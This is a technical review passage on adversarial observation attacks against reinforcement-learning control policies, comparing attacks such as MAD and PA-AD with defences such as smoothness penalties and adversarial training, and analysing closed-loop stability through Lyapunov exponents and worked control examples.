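The theorem gives no useful bound for a deterministic policy with continuous actions. If a perturbation changes the torque from 1.000 to 1.001, the old and new distributions each put all their probability on a different number, so the total variation distance is 1, the same as for a change from −2 to 2. For a DQN, the distance is 0 if the top action stays the same and 1 if it changes, so the theorem guarantees only that an attack does no harm if it never changes the action.

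Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by adding normally distributed noise, with standard deviation σ, to the deterministic action. This makes the distance proportional to the change in action when that change is small. (Their formula gives twice the distance used in Theorem 5 because it omits a factor of ½.) The guarantee then covers the noisy policy. A larger σ reduces the distance but makes the policy less precise.

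Another route is to describe how much the task punishes a wrong action. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the unattacked policy afterwards. If Q changes by at most K per unit change in the action, a standard identity called the performance difference lemma implies that the attack costs at most

K · Lε / (1 − γ).

With K = 0.5, L = 2, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 0.5 × 0.02 × 100 = 1. This limit applies to deterministic policies, and K quantifies the third premise. But K is hard to establish for a real task and can be very large, for example near the top of a pendulum's swing.

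### Penalising changes in the action

Although Theorem 5 rarely gives a useful number, it suggests a training method: keep the action distribution from changing much within the ball. Zhang and colleagues add a penalty to the ordinary training objective. For a normally distributed action with mean μ(s), it is

½ Σₛ max over ŝ in B(s) of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))²/σ²,

multiplied by a weight κ that sets its importance. With several action dimensions, the penalty adds up one such term for each. Apart from the scaling by σ, the quantity inside the maximum is the square of the perturbation ratio's numerator, so the method trains directly for a small change in action at a given budget. For DQN, the corresponding penalty falls as the chosen action's lead over its rivals grows, up to a set margin. The sum covers only the states the agent visits during training, whereas the theorem needs the maximum over all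 states.

Plain gradient ascent cannot find the worst ŝ if it starts at ŝ = s, because the penalty is at its minimum of zero there, so its gradient is zero. One solution is to add random noise to each gradient step, which finds a large change but perhaps not the largest. The other is to replace the network's nonlinear units with simpler bounds and compute an upper bound on the change. The true maximum cannot exceed this upper bound, so reducing the bound limits the maximum too.

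With PPO, the noisy-gradient version raised the return under the strongest of five attacks from 733 to 1,403 on Hopper, from 914 to 2,468 on Walker2d and from 884 to 6,074 on Humanoid. It also raised Humanoid's return without an attack from 5,271 to 6,624. Simply training on attacked observations did badly. A Hopper policy attacked on half its training steps scored 174 even without an attack, compared with 3,168 for ordinary training.

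The solver used in training can greatly affect a policy's reward under attack. In a task where a cart balances a pole, Zhang and colleagues trained deterministic policies that all scored 1,000 without an attack. Under attack, the ordinary policy scored 92, the one trained with noisy gradients scored 423, and the one trained with upper limits scored 1,000. But on Humanoid, noisy gradients gave the better result.

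### The maximal action difference attack

An attacker can instead maximise the same quantity. The maximal action difference (MAD) attack, from the same paper, searches the ball for the false state that gives the largest KL divergence between the policy's action distributions in the true and false states. For a normal distribution with fixed spread, this means moving the mean action as far as possible, with each component measured in units of its own σ. The attack needs only the policy, and it comes about as close as an attack can to measuring the perturbation ratio's numerator.

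But the action furthest from the original is not necessarily the worst one. Suppose the pendulum policy would apply a torque of 1.0, and false observations within the budget can produce any torque from 0.7 to 1.5. MAD produces 1.5 because it is furthest from 1.0. If the rod needs at least 0.8 to get over the top, the smaller change to 0.7 makes it fall back.

The largest change in action probabilities can help the agent. In the three-state example, a policy might stay with probability 0.4 in S1, 0.6 in S2 and 0.1 in S3. When the agent is in S1, showing it S3 changes its action probabilities most but raises its chance of making the rewarded move from 0.6 to 0.9. Showing it S2 changes them less but lowers that chance to 0.4.

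Zhang and colleagues found large differences of this kind in practice. On Walker2d, MAD lowered an ordinary policy's return only from 4,620 to 4,469. Robust Sarsa, a value-guided attack that learns its estimate of Q from the policy's behavior, lowered the same policy's return to 914. On Humanoid, the two attacks did almost equal damage, lowering the return from 5,271 to 1,140 and 1,036. A policy's return under MAD therefore does not reliably predict its return under an attack that accounts for reward.

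### Attacks that plan ahead

Robust Sarsa is still limited because its Q estimates the return on the assumption that the policy acts without interference after the current step. An attacker who will also be present later can do better by preparing a future attack. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with an example in which a myopic attacker only stops the agent from taking its best action at each step, while the strongest attacker leads it towards a trap. Suppose one false observation makes the agent waste a step and lose 1 point, while another sends it down a side path without any immediate loss. The second is the better attack if the attacker can then push the agent from that path into a trap where it loses 100 points.

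Finding such plans is a reinforcement learning problem. For the attacker, the fixed policy and its environment together form one larger environment. The attacker's action is the perturbation, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, trained a second neural network as the attacker. At each step the network outputs a perturbation, the program clips it to the budget, the victim policy acts on the false observation, and the attacker learns from the result. The attacker can treat the victim as a black box because it doesn't need the victim's gradients.

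They also showed that planned attacks can succeed against a policy that isn't a neural network. In a small grid with traps, they calculated an optimal policy exactly and stored its action for every cell. An adversary that could only misreport the agent's position as a neighbouring cell made it step on a trap repeatedly. A policy that remembered past observations avoided almost all the harm. The weakness arises because neighbouring cells require different actions, so smoothing a network would not remove it.

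A learned attacker is hard to train when observations are images, because it has to choose a value for every pixel. Sun and colleagues' method, PA-AD, divides the work between a "director" and an "actor". The director uses reinforcement learning to learn which way to push the victim's action. The actor then uses the victim's gradients to find the false observation that pushes the action furthest in that direction. In an Atari game, the director chooses one of at most 18 actions instead of setting tens of thousands of pixel values.

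Sun and colleagues prove that an attacker can push the action as far as possible without weakening the attack, provided the direction is right. The perturbation ratio is therefore more limited as a measure of harm, because the effect on reward depends on the direction an action moves as well as the distance. MAD picks the direction that moves the action farthest, while PA-AD learns which direction reduces reward the most.

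The table compares the attacks on the same victims and with the same ℓ∞ budgets. SA-PPO is PPO with the smoothness penalty.

| Task and budget | Victim | Clean return | MAD | Learned adversary | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | PPO | 3,167 | 1,410 | 636 | 160 |
| Hopper, 0.075 | SA-PPO | 3,705 | 2,652 | 1,076 | 856 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | PPO | 4,472 | 2,869 | 1,086 | 804 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | SA-PPO | 4,487 | 3,668 | 2,908 | 1,042 |
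| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | PPO | 7,117 | 1,836 | −660 | −356 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | SA-PPO | 3,632 | 3,624 | 3,028 | 2,512 |
| Ant, 0.15 | PPO | 5,687 | 1,759 | −872 | −2,580 |
| Ant, 0.15 | SA-PPO | 4,292 | 4,662 | 2,511 | −1,296 |

Against the ordinary policies, MAD reduced the clean return by 36 to 74 per cent, and the stronger of the two planned attacks reduced it by 82 to 145 per cent. The loss can exceed 100 per cent because these robots lose points for moving backwards, and the planned attacks made them do so. PA-AD did the most damage in every case except against the ordinary HalfCheetah policy, where the learned adversary did more.

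The SA-PPO results give more reason to doubt that a low ratio means a policy is robust. SA-PPO's penalty reduces the same change in action that MAD tries to increase, so MAD is a poor independent test of it. MAD did no measurable harm to SA-PPO on HalfCheetah and Ant, and Ant's average return rose slightly. But PA-AD left the HalfCheetah policy with 69 per cent of its clean return and drove the Ant policy's return far below zero. MAD's results did not show that the HalfCheetah policy was fairly robust and the Ant policy was not. The penalty still helped, since SA-PPO kept more reward than PPO under every attack in the table. The tested policies always took their mean action, so Theorem 5's guarantee does not cover them.

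In Pong, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.0002, Sun and colleagues used PA-AD to cut a DQN's score from 21 to −21, the lowest possible. MAD left the score at 15, and the attacker that had to choose the change to every pixel left it at 20. Planning explains only part of the gap between MAD and PA-AD, since a myopic attack that made the agent's preferred action less likely cut the score to −10. That attack probably did more damage than MAD because MAD can change the action probabilities a great deal without changing which action is most likely.

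### Training against planned attacks

Making the network smoother has limited benefit if part of the weakness lies in which actions the policy chooses. Zhang and colleagues tested this in their 2021 paper by raising the weight κ on the smoothness penalty for Hopper. At the largest weight, the clean return fell to 1,436, and no weight gave as high a return under attack as their alternative, ATLA, which alternates between training the agent against the current adversary and training the adversary against the new agent. The best version of ATLA added the smoothness penalty and a network with memory. Its lowest return on Ant under six kinds of attack was 3,765, compared with 2,511 for SA-PPO.

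PA-AD later reduced the same Ant policy's return to 220, so a return measured under a learned attack is only an upper limit on the worst-case return. Sun and colleagues then trained a policy with PA-AD in the loop, and it kept a return of 2,986 under that attack.

Alternating training needs many runs of the environment, since both sides have to learn. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) removes the separate training of the adversary. Its method, VALT, builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses stored experience and so needs fewer steps. Because the adversary's expected return is the negative of the agent's, the agent's own estimate of Q can guide the adversary, as long as the agent learns that estimate assuming the attack continues.

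VALT also softens the worst case by not always showing the policy the most harmful observation. One version (VALT-SOFT) draws false observations at random, favouring those that lead to low returns. The other (VALT-EPS) mixes the worst observation a gradient search can find with uniformly random ones. On HalfCheetah, VALT needed a million steps, compared with ten million for ATLA.

Nakanishi and colleagues tested every policy against MAD, Robust Sarsa, gradient attacks on the value estimate, and both planned attacks, each trained in two ways. In the table, "smoothed" means trained with the smoothness penalty alone.

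| Task | Policy | Clean return | MAD | Lowest under any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Smoothed SAC | 6,350 | 5,837 | 2,026 |
| HalfCheetah | VALT-EPS | 6,027 | 5,850 | 4,647 |
| Walker2d | Smoothed PPO | 4,323 | 4,305 | 281 |
| Walker2d | Smoothed SAC | 5,840 | 5,784 | 5,180 |
| Walker2d | VALT-SOFT | 5,604 | 5,579 | 4,981 |
| Ant | Smoothed PPO | 5,543 | 5,333 | 3,196 |
| Ant | Smoothed SAC | 6,790 | 4,847 | 68 |
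| Ant | VALT-SOFT | 6,719 | 5,287 | 2,757 |

The two HalfCheetah policies have almost the same return under MAD, but one keeps more than twice as much as the other in the worst case. The gap is wider on Walker2d, where MAD reduced each smoothed policy's return by about 1 per cent or less, but the strongest attack reduced one to 281 and left the other with 5,180. Planning for attacks is not always better than smoothing, because a smoothed policy had the best worst-case score on both Walker2d and Ant.

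The average reward of 281 also depends heavily on how the attacker was trained. PA-AD reached it when its director learned with SAC, but the same victim kept 3,967 when the director learned with PPO. Rewards also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 898 around the average of 281.

Choosing the attack size for training is a separate difficulty, because the same perturbation can be harmless in one state and fatal in another. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a narrow bridge. In open country, an attacker can hide almost everything from the agent and it can still reach its goal. On the bridge, the same attack makes crossing impossible, so an agent that always faces it there never learns how to cross.

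The method therefore adjusts the attack to each state, so that an agent that has adapted to the attack can still earn the worst-case return plus a chosen fraction of the gap between the worst-case and clean returns. If the clean return is 100, the worst case is 20 and the fraction is 0.6, the agent must still be able to earn 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68. A network estimates the return for attacks of different sizes, and the method looks for the largest size whose estimated return meets this target.

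Schott and colleagues used these attacks to fine-tune a SAC policy for HalfCheetah. Training at one fixed attack size produced policies that were robust mainly at that size, and training at random sizes gave broader but weaker protection. Preserving a fraction of 0.6 gave higher returns than either method, both without attacks and at every attack size they tested. The experiments cover only one task, with three training runs for each setting. The main comparison uses a one-step gradient attack guided by Q, so it doesn't show how well these policies would withstand an attacker that plans.

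## From one step to a whole trajectory

The fourth premise is that small errors do little harm over the whole trajectory. Whether they shrink or grow depends on the closed loop of policy and environment. If the environment amplifies errors, the policy has to correct them, which it can do only if its actions depend on its observations.

### What happens to a small error in one step

Suppose the environment is deterministic, with next state s′ = T(s, a), and the policy observes the whole state. Nasir and Zenati (2025), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, combine the two into a single function, s′ = T(s, π(s)). If the true state is off by a small amount d, the error reaches the next state by two routes:

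1. The environment carries the error forward directly. This contributes Ad, where A is the Jacobian of T with respect to the state.
2. The policy sees the displaced state and changes its action by Jd, where J is the policy's Jacobian. The environment turns this into a further change of BJd, where B is the Jacobian of T with respect to the action.

To first order, the error after one step is

d′ = (A + BJ)d.

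*The Power of Learned Locally Linear Models for Nonlinear Policy Optimization* (2023) uses the same two matrices, A and B, for systems that run in continuous time. If an attacker also adds δ to the observation, the policy responds to d + δ, and the error becomes

d′ = (A + BJ)d + BJδ.

The policy's Jacobian, J, appears in two terms. Making it smaller weakens the attacker's effect, BJδ, but also the policy's response to existing errors, BJd. The perturbation ratio measures only the size of J, so it gives no information about A, B, or whether the policy's response reduces an error or adds to it.

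A policy with J = 0 is unaffected by false observations, but its actions also don't respond to changes in the state, so d′ = Ad. Control engineers call this open-loop control. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) notes that keeping a system near a target often requires feedback instead.

### When a less sensitive policy is more fragile

The simplest unstable environment has one number as its state:

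x′ = 1.2x + u.

The goal is to keep x at 0. Without control, any error grows by 20 per cent per step. The policy is u = −k(x + δ), where the attacker chooses a δ between −ε and ε at each step. The policy's perturbation ratio is k for every observation and every perturbation size, so the estimate is exact.

Substituting the policy into the environment gives

x′ = (1.2 − k)x − kδ.

Without an attack, x shrinks towards 0 only if 1.2 − k lies between −1 and 1, so k must be between 0.2 and 2.2. A policy with k = 0.1 has a very low ratio, but any error grows by 10 per cent per step even without an attack.

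Under attack, the new error is at most |1.2 − k| times the old one, plus kε. Adding up these contributions over a long run gives a geometric series with the sum

kε / (1 − |1.2 − k|).

An attacker can get arbitrarily close to this limit by choosing the sign of δ so that both terms push x the same way. The table compares this attack with a constant sensor offset and with random noise that is independent from step to step. It gives the error as a multiple of ε for the attack, of the offset for the constant disturbance, and of the noise's standard deviation for the random one. For noise, the error is the standard deviation of x.

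| k | 1.2 − k | Worst attack | Constant offset | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | no limit | no limit | no limit |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.69 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2.0 | −0.8 | 10.0 | 1.1 | 3.3 |

The policy with k = 1.2 is the best choice against an attacker. The policy with k = 0.3 is a quarter as sensitive, but an attacker can push its state 2.5 times as far from the target, because it corrects errors so slowly that a constant false reading gradually moves the state away. The policy with k = 2 overcorrects, and the attacker exploits this by reversing the sign of δ at every step.

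The ranking is different under random noise. The policy with k = 0.3 does best of the four because it reacts little to each reading, so the errors mostly average out. The best value of k for noise is about 0.37, but an attacker can still cause an error of 2.2ε at that value. A policy can therefore do better in a test with random noise and still be easier to attack.

A low ratio is more reassuring if the environment damps errors by itself. With x′ = 0.5x + u and the same kind of policy, the worst error is 0.17ε for k = 0.1, 0.5ε for k = 0.5 and 2ε for k = 1. Lowering k always lowers the worst error here, because the environment is stable without the policy.

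With more than one state variable, even a stable environment does not make a low ratio safe. Take

x′ = 0.5x + 10y and y′ = 0.5y + u.

With u = 0, both variables shrink to zero. With u = 0.04x, the closed loop has an eigenvalue of 0.5 + √0.4 ≈ 1.13, so errors grow by about 13 per cent per step. With u = −0.04x, both eigenvalues have a magnitude of about 0.81, and errors die out. Both policies have a ratio of 0.04, but they respond to x in opposite directions. The environment multiplies y by 10 as it passes into x, so only a ratio below about 0.025 guarantees stability for every linear policy.

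*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves a related result for policies that learn by copying an expert. In the control problems it constructs, the environment is stable both by itself and under the expert's control. Even so, when a smooth, deterministic learned policy acts, its error can exceed the error achievable on the expert's own states by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the run. The initial mistakes come from imperfect copying rather than an attacker, but the loop can amplify them in the same way.

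### Guarantees that include the environment

Al Makdah, Krishnan and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations*, study the same kind of attack on policies that copy an expert. They warn that limiting a controller's sensitivity may not make the closed loop robust. Their stability theorem limits how far the attacked trajectory can stray from the expert's clean one. The limit grows with

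Lε + e,

where L is the learned policy's Lipschitz constant, ε is the budget and e is the largest difference between the policy's action and the expert's. Lowering L reduces the first term, but if L falls below the expert's own constant, e has to rise.

Their example of a vehicle following a path shows how much this matters. The expert's constant is 0.51, the training data lie within a distance of 2 from the origin, and the attacker's budget is 0.5. A perfect copy has Lε + e = 0.51 × 0.5 + 0 ≈ 0.26. If L is capped at 0.1, the learned policy's action can change by at most 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 from one side of the region to the other, while the expert's changes by 0.51 × 4 = 2.04. The learned policy must therefore be wrong somewhere by at least half the difference, 0.82, which makes Lε + e at least 0.87.

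In simulation, the policy with a limit of 0.1 followed the path poorly even with accurate observations, but false observations hardly made it worse. The policy with a limit of 1 copied the expert exactly and followed the path well, but its performance deteriorated under disturbance. Al Makdah and colleagues measure robustness by how much a policy's cost rises above its own cost with accurate observations, so a consistently mediocre policy counts as robust. The vehicle also coasts without control and does not amplify errors exponentially, so weak control is less dangerous than in the unstable example.

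A second theorem bounds that rise in cost. The bound shrinks as L does, but it also contains the factor M²/(1 − γβ²), where M and β are constants such that an error in the closed loop is at most Mβᵗ times its initial size after t steps. In the unstable one-variable example, M is 1 and β is |1.2 − k|. Reducing k from 1.2 to 0.3 raises β from 0 to 0.9 and, with γ = 0.99, makes this factor about five times as large. A lower Lipschitz constant is therefore certain to tighten the bound only if the loop damps errors at least as quickly as before.

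*Neural-ESO* (2026) also finds that an intermediate sensitivity works best. Its controller combines a neural network with a component that estimates and cancels disturbances. With the network's Lipschitz constant set to 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 2, the mean tracking error was 2.73, 0.71, 0.37 and 1.43 centimetres. In conditions outside the training data, it was 1.69, 0.63, 1.53 and 2.59 centimetres. The paper attributes the poor result at 0.2 to underfitting (the network could not represent the function it had to learn) and the one at 2 to excessive sensitivity to noise and extrapolation errors. These errors were not measured under attack, and the constant applies only to the network, not the whole controller.

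### The maximal Lyapunov exponent

For a nonlinear policy, A, B and J vary along the trajectory, so the error after t steps is the initial error multiplied in turn by t different matrices of the form A + BJ. Metz, Freeman and colleagues explain in *Gradients are Not All You Need* (2021) that such products tend to shrink if the matrices' eigenvalues have magnitudes below 1, and can grow exponentially if some are above 1.

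This rule is exact for a constant matrix but can fail when the matrix changes between steps, so growth has to be measured along the trajectory. Suppose odd steps turn an error (x, y) into (2y, 0) and even steps turn it into (0, 2x). Each step's matrix has only zero eigenvalues, yet an error of (0, 1) becomes (2, 0) and then (0, 4), quadrupling every two steps.

The maximal Lyapunov exponent does this. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, define it for a closed loop as the largest long-run value of

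λ = (1/t) · ln(‖dₜ‖ / ‖d₀‖),

where d₀ is a vanishingly small displacement of the true starting state and dₜ is the resulting displacement t steps later. The fraction inside the logarithm is a perturbation ratio between states, and λ is its average exponential growth rate per step. With λ = 0.1, a small error doubles about every seven steps. With λ = −0.1, it halves in the same time.

In the unstable one-variable example, λ is ln|1.2 − k|, which is 0.10 for k = 0.1, −0.11 for k = 0.3 and −0.22 for k = 2. The policy with k = 2 has a lower exponent than the one with k = 0.3, although an attacker can cause an error more than three times as large. The exponent measures how fast an existing error fades, but not the new error BJδ that the attacker adds at each step. Neither the ratio nor the exponent is enough to predict the damage.

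### Estimating the exponent

The usual method comes from Giancarlo Benettin and colleagues, who published it in 1980. In its simplest form, which *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) describes for a model of competing advertisers, it follows two trajectories:

1. Start one simulation at a chosen state and a second at a tiny distance d₀ from it.
2. Run both for a fixed number of steps, with the policy choosing the actions in each.
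3. Measure the new distance d and record ln(d/d₀).
4. Move the second state back to a distance of d₀ from the first, keeping the direction of the gap between them.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, discard the early results, and divide the sum of the remaining logarithms by the number of steps they cover.

If a gap of 0.0001 grows to 0.00027 over ten steps, that stretch contributes ln(2.7)/10, or about 0.1 per step.

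Step 4 keeps the gap small enough for the linear approximation to hold, as ChaosBook's *Lyapunov Exponents* (2017) explains. *Chaos in time delay systems, an educational review* (2019) shows that without this step, the gap in a chaotic system whose states stay within a limited region grows to roughly the size of that region and then stops, whatever its initial size. For example, if the true exponent is 0.16 and the region has a size of 1, a gap of 0.0001 reaches that size after about 58 steps. Comparing the gap only at the first and last of 1,000 steps would then give an exponent of 0.009, about a seventeenth of the true value.

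To estimate more than one exponent, the method follows several displacements at once and regularly makes them perpendicular again, because otherwise they would all turn towards the direction of fastest growth. The sum of all the exponents is the growth rate of a small volume of states. A positive largest exponent with a negative sum is a common sign of chaos, in which nearby trajectories separate exponentially but stay within a limited region.

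A positive largest Lyapunov exponent and a negative sum of exponents do not together prove chaos. The map x′ = 1.5x, y′ = 0.5y has exponents 0.41 and −0.69, which meet both conditions, but x just grows without bound. Wang and colleagues also point out that an unstable fixed point can have a positive exponent without chaos.

Nasir and Zenati use the finite-time exponent for a limited number of steps. They compute it by taking the Jacobian of the state after t steps with respect to the starting state, then dividing the logarithm of its largest singular value by t. If this exponent is at most σ throughout a convex region, two states that start there can be at most e^(σt) times as far apart after t steps. With σ = 0.1 and t = 50, the factor is 148, so the bound guarantees a final gap below 0.1 only if the initial gap is below about 0.0007. The guarantee covers one displacement of the true state,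 not repeated false observations.

A high finite-time exponent isn't always a fault. Two robots that start almost side by side may have to pass an obstacle on opposite sides, so their trajectories diverge. Nasir and Zenati look for high values around obstacles and take them as evidence that the policy steers away from danger.

### From diverging states to lost reward

Wang and colleagues show that the discounted return has a finite Lipschitz constant with respect to the starting state if the exponent λ is below −ln γ, which is about 0.01 for γ = 0.99. Below this threshold, discounting reduces the weight of later rewards faster than the trajectories separate. Above it, a much weaker bound holds, and a displacement of size d changes the return by at most a constant times d^p, where p = −ln γ/λ.

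With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.16, p is about 0.06. Making the displacement 10,000 times smaller then lowers the upper limit on the change in return by a factor of only 1.8. The actual change may be much smaller than this limit.

One of their examples nearly reaches the limit. The state lies between −1 and 1. The policy multiplies it by a constant, and the result, clipped to that range, becomes the next state. The cost at each step is the distance from 0. With a constant of 1.2 and γ = 0.99, starting at 0 gives a total discounted cost of 0, while starting a millionth away gives at least 46 out of a possible 100. The system is not chaotic, because every trajectory that starts away from 0 goes to 1 or −1 and stays there. The environment adds no instability of its own here, so lowering the policy's ratio below 1 would solve the problem.

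### Trained policies can make the loop chaotic

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, estimated these exponents for policies trained on seven tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated robots. For each task, they trained three policies with SAC, three with TD3 (another method that learns from stored experience) and three with Dreamer V3, which trains its policy on futures predicted by a learned model of the environment.

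For each policy, they displaced the true state by 0.0001 along every state dimension and ran the simulation for 1,000 steps, resetting the displacements every ten steps. They averaged the results over 20 starting states. An observation attack changes what the policy observes rather than the true state, but a single false observation displaces the next state by about BJδ, and that displacement then evolves through the closed loop like any other.

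In the three simpler tasks (moving a point to a target, balancing a pole on a cart, and swinging the pole up), SAC and TD3 had negative exponents, so nearby trajectories converged. Dreamer V3 had small positive exponents. In the four harder tasks (Walker Stand, Walker Walk, Walker Run and Cheetah Run), all three methods produced chaotic motion. In one Walker Walk example under SAC, changing the torso's starting angle by 0.0005 degrees led to clearly different behaviour after about 50 steps.

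With a controller that took no action, the exponent was zero in every task. The policies therefore made the loop more stable in some tasks and less stable in others. This baseline doesn't show that the tasks need no feedback, because an uncontrolled pole soon falls and the average mostly covers its motion after the fall, not the unstable upright position.

Chaotic motion can also occur with a high reward. Dreamer V3's highest exponent was 0.169, on Walker Stand, where it scored 973 out of 1,000. A robot's joints can move unpredictably while its torso stays upright. But Young and Pugeault found that the sequence of rewards was also chaotic in the four harder tasks. For an SAC policy on Walker Walk, they varied the size of one initial displacement in a fixed direction. Some sizes greatly reduced the total reward, even though the policy did well on average.

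### Penalising divergence during training

To make Dreamer V3 more stable, Young and Pugeault added a penalty to its training objective. The learned model predicts three possible futures from the same starting point, and the penalty is the variance between them, in both the predicted states and the model's internal memory. This method does not compute the Lyapunov exponent itself, and it depends on the learned model being accurate.

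They then tested the policies by adding Gaussian noise to every observation, with standard deviations from 0 to 1. The table gives the estimated exponents, the average rewards without noise, and the effect of the penalty on the reward under noise.

| Task | Exponent, original | Exponent, with penalty | Clean reward, original | Clean reward, with penalty | Reward under noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
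| Pointmass | 0.0326 | −0.0275 | 870 | 881 | not reported |
| Cartpole Balance | 0.0249 | 0.0231 | 979 | 971 | better |
| Cartpole Swingup | 0.0149 | 0.0235 | 781 | 866 | better |
| Walker Stand | 0.1688 | 0.0654 | 973 | 962 | similar |
| Walker Walk | 0.1614 | 0.1405 | 949 | 951 | better |
| Walker Run | 0.1345 | 0.1106 | 646 | 698 | better |
| Cheetah Run | 0.0337 | 0.0283 | 738 | 675 | similar |

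The penalty lowered the exponent in six of the seven tasks and improved the reward under noise in four of the six tasks with noise results. But the two improvements did not always occur together. Walker Stand had by far the largest fall in its exponent among those six, without a clear gain under noise. On Cartpole Swingup, the reward under noise improved even though the exponent rose. Its reward without noise rose too, so the penalty may have produced a better policy for some other reason. Young and Pugeault do not report the spread of the exponents with the penalty, and some of the smaller changes could be differences between training runs.

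The size of the disturbances may explain part of the mismatch. An error of 0.0001 would grow to 1 in about 55 steps at an exponent of 0.1688 and in about 141 steps at 0.0654, both a small part of a 1,000-step run. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 is already large, and it is added at every step. The exponent describes how tiny displacements grow, so it need not predict the response to noise this large.

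Young and Pugeault also argue that an attacker could exploit the chaos by repeatedly nudging the robot towards low-reward trajectories. In their conference slides, they state that adversarial methods can do this. However, they tested only Gaussian noise, so their claim about attacks is untested.

The argument is plausible, because small perturbations have large later effects in a chaotic loop, and an attacker that plans ahead could learn to use them. But chaos also makes those effects hard to predict without extremely precise knowledge of the state and the dynamics. An attacker that can watch the robot and adjust its perturbation at every step doesn't need to predict as far ahead, but it still gains little if all the nearby trajectories earn high rewards.

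### Fine-tuning towards one trajectory

*GIFT* (Young and Pugeault, 2026) attributes much of the instability to reward functions that leave parts of the state unconstrained. For example, the usual reward for Humanoid Walk depends on the torso's height, angle and speed, so it does little to make the arms and legs follow a repeatable path.

GIFT starts with a trained policy and runs it for 1,000 steps from each of 128 starting states. It keeps the sequence of observations that earned the most reward and then continues training with a new reward for following that sequence. At each step, it finds the recorded observation closest to the current one and takes the next in the recording as the target. If the robot's next observation is at distance q from the target, the reward is

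1 / (1 + (17/3)q²).

This is 1 for an exact match, 0.95 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.15 at a distance of 1. This stage does not use the original task reward. Young and Pugeault tested GIFT on policies trained with SAC and PPO, again with three training runs for each. The table shows the averages before and after fine-tuning for five of the six tasks.

| Task | SAC exponent | SAC reward | PPO exponent | PPO reward |
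|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Walk | 0.0661 → 0.0047 | 976 → 974 | 0.0455 → 0.0526 | 961 → 904 |
| Walker Run | 0.0841 → 0.0106 | 759 → 735 | 0.1068 → 0.0635 | 656 → 635 |
| Humanoid Stand | 0.0654 → 0.0057 | 937 → 962 | 0.0116 → 0.0036 | 83.5 → 13.3 |
| Humanoid Walk | 0.1918 → 0.0034 | 920 → 940 | 0.0117 → 0.0048 | 27.6 → 3.7 |
| Humanoid Run | 0.2058 → 0.0040 | 282 → 346 | 0.0096 → 0.0064 | 11.8 → 7.6 |

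On Humanoid Walk, a small error under the original SAC policy doubled about every four steps. After fine-tuning, it took about 200 steps to double, so it would grow only about thirtyfold over a run of 1,000 steps. SAC's rewards stayed about the same or rose. Young and Pugeault explain that instability sometimes made the original SAC policies fall over.

PPO improved much less. On Walker Walk its exponent rose slightly, well within the spread between runs. On the other tasks the exponents fell by factors of 1.3 to 3.2, although the paper describes a reduction of about an order of magnitude for both methods. Rewards on all three Humanoid tasks, already very low, fell further. PPO had evidently not learned those tasks, so the best recorded trajectory was a poor target. Its original Humanoid policies had much lower exponents than SAC's, which shows that a policy can be fairly stable and still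 fail at its task.

All the exponents remained positive, so GIFT slowed the divergence without eliminating it. The experiments included no observation noise or attacks. Young and Pugeault did not measure the policies' perturbation ratios in either paper, so we cannot tell from their results whether a more stable loop came with a less sensitive policy. Following one trajectory closely might require a more sensitive policy.

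*Reinforcement learning at the edge of chaos* (Young, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Glasgow, brings the two methods together and frames the problem as one of predictability. It presents the penalty on diverging futures as an adjustable way for designers to trade some task performance for more predictable behaviour. Predictability matters to anyone who has to know where a robot will be, even if its reward is not at risk, but it differs from resistance to attack. In the one-variable example, the policies with k = 0.3 and k = 2 both bring the state predictably back to 0 when the observations are accurate, yet an attacker can push the state more than three times as far from 0 when k = 2.

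## Do policies with lower sensitivity withstand attacks better?

The most direct way to test whether a low ratio implies robustness is to train policies with different sensitivities for the same task and attack them all. Barbara and colleagues did this for the pendulum and for Pong. Among policies that played well when not attacked, the less sensitive ones generally withstood larger attacks. Across all the policies, the ratio predicted robustness much less well, because some of the least sensitive ones could barely play. Most later studies reduced sensitivity for other purposes, such as smoother robot motion, and few tested the resulting policies against attacks.

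### Layers that limit sensitivity by construction

A designer can choose a cap on the Lipschitz constant before training and build the network from layers that cannot exceed it. If no layer increases distances, the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Multiplying both its input and its output by √C raises the limit to C, which is then a certified upper bound whatever weights training produces. SortRL's sorting layers do this for the ℓ∞ norm. Barbara and colleagues compared four layers for the ℓ2 norm:

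- Spectral normalisation divides a layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value. The matrix diag(10, 0.1), which multiplies one input by 10 and the other by 0.1, becomes diag(1, 0.01).
- An almost-orthogonal Lipschitz (AOL) layer rescales each column of the matrix separately, and shrinks a column more if it overlaps with others. The columns of diag(10, 0.1) do not overlap, so the matrix becomes diag(1, 1), which preserves all distances.
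- A Cayley layer always preserves distances. It takes an unrestricted square matrix P, computes S = P − Pᵀ and uses the weights (I − S)(I + S)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. If P has a 1 in its top right corner and zeros elsewhere, the result is a rotation by 90 degrees.
- A Sandwich layer puts the activation function φ between two matrices and limits only their combined effect. It computes √2·AᵀΨ·φ(√2·Ψ⁻¹Bx + b), where Ψ is diagonal with positive entries and AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I.

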